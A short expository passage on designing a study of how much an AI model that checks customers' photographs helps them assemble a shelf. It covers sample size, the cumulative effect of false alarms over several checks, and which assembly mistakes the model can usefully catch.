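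Researchers could measure how much a model helps ordinary customers by having one group build a shelf with the manual alone and another with the manual and a model that checks their photographs. If 40% of the first group finished with a mistake and the model cut this to 20%, the study would need about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

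The researchers should also record how often people take apart something they had built correctly. Suppose the model raises a false alarm on 10% of photographs of correct assembly, and a customer asks it to check each of ten steps. Even if the customer makes no mistakes, there is a 65% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. An experienced builder might check again and ignore the warning, but a nervous beginner might start unscrewing the shelf.

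The customer would notice some mistakes without the model, because the next part wouldn't fit. With these, the model can at most save the time between making the mistake and noticing it. It would help more with a panel that fits either way round, because the customer might otherwise not notice the mistake until the shelf is standing against the wall.
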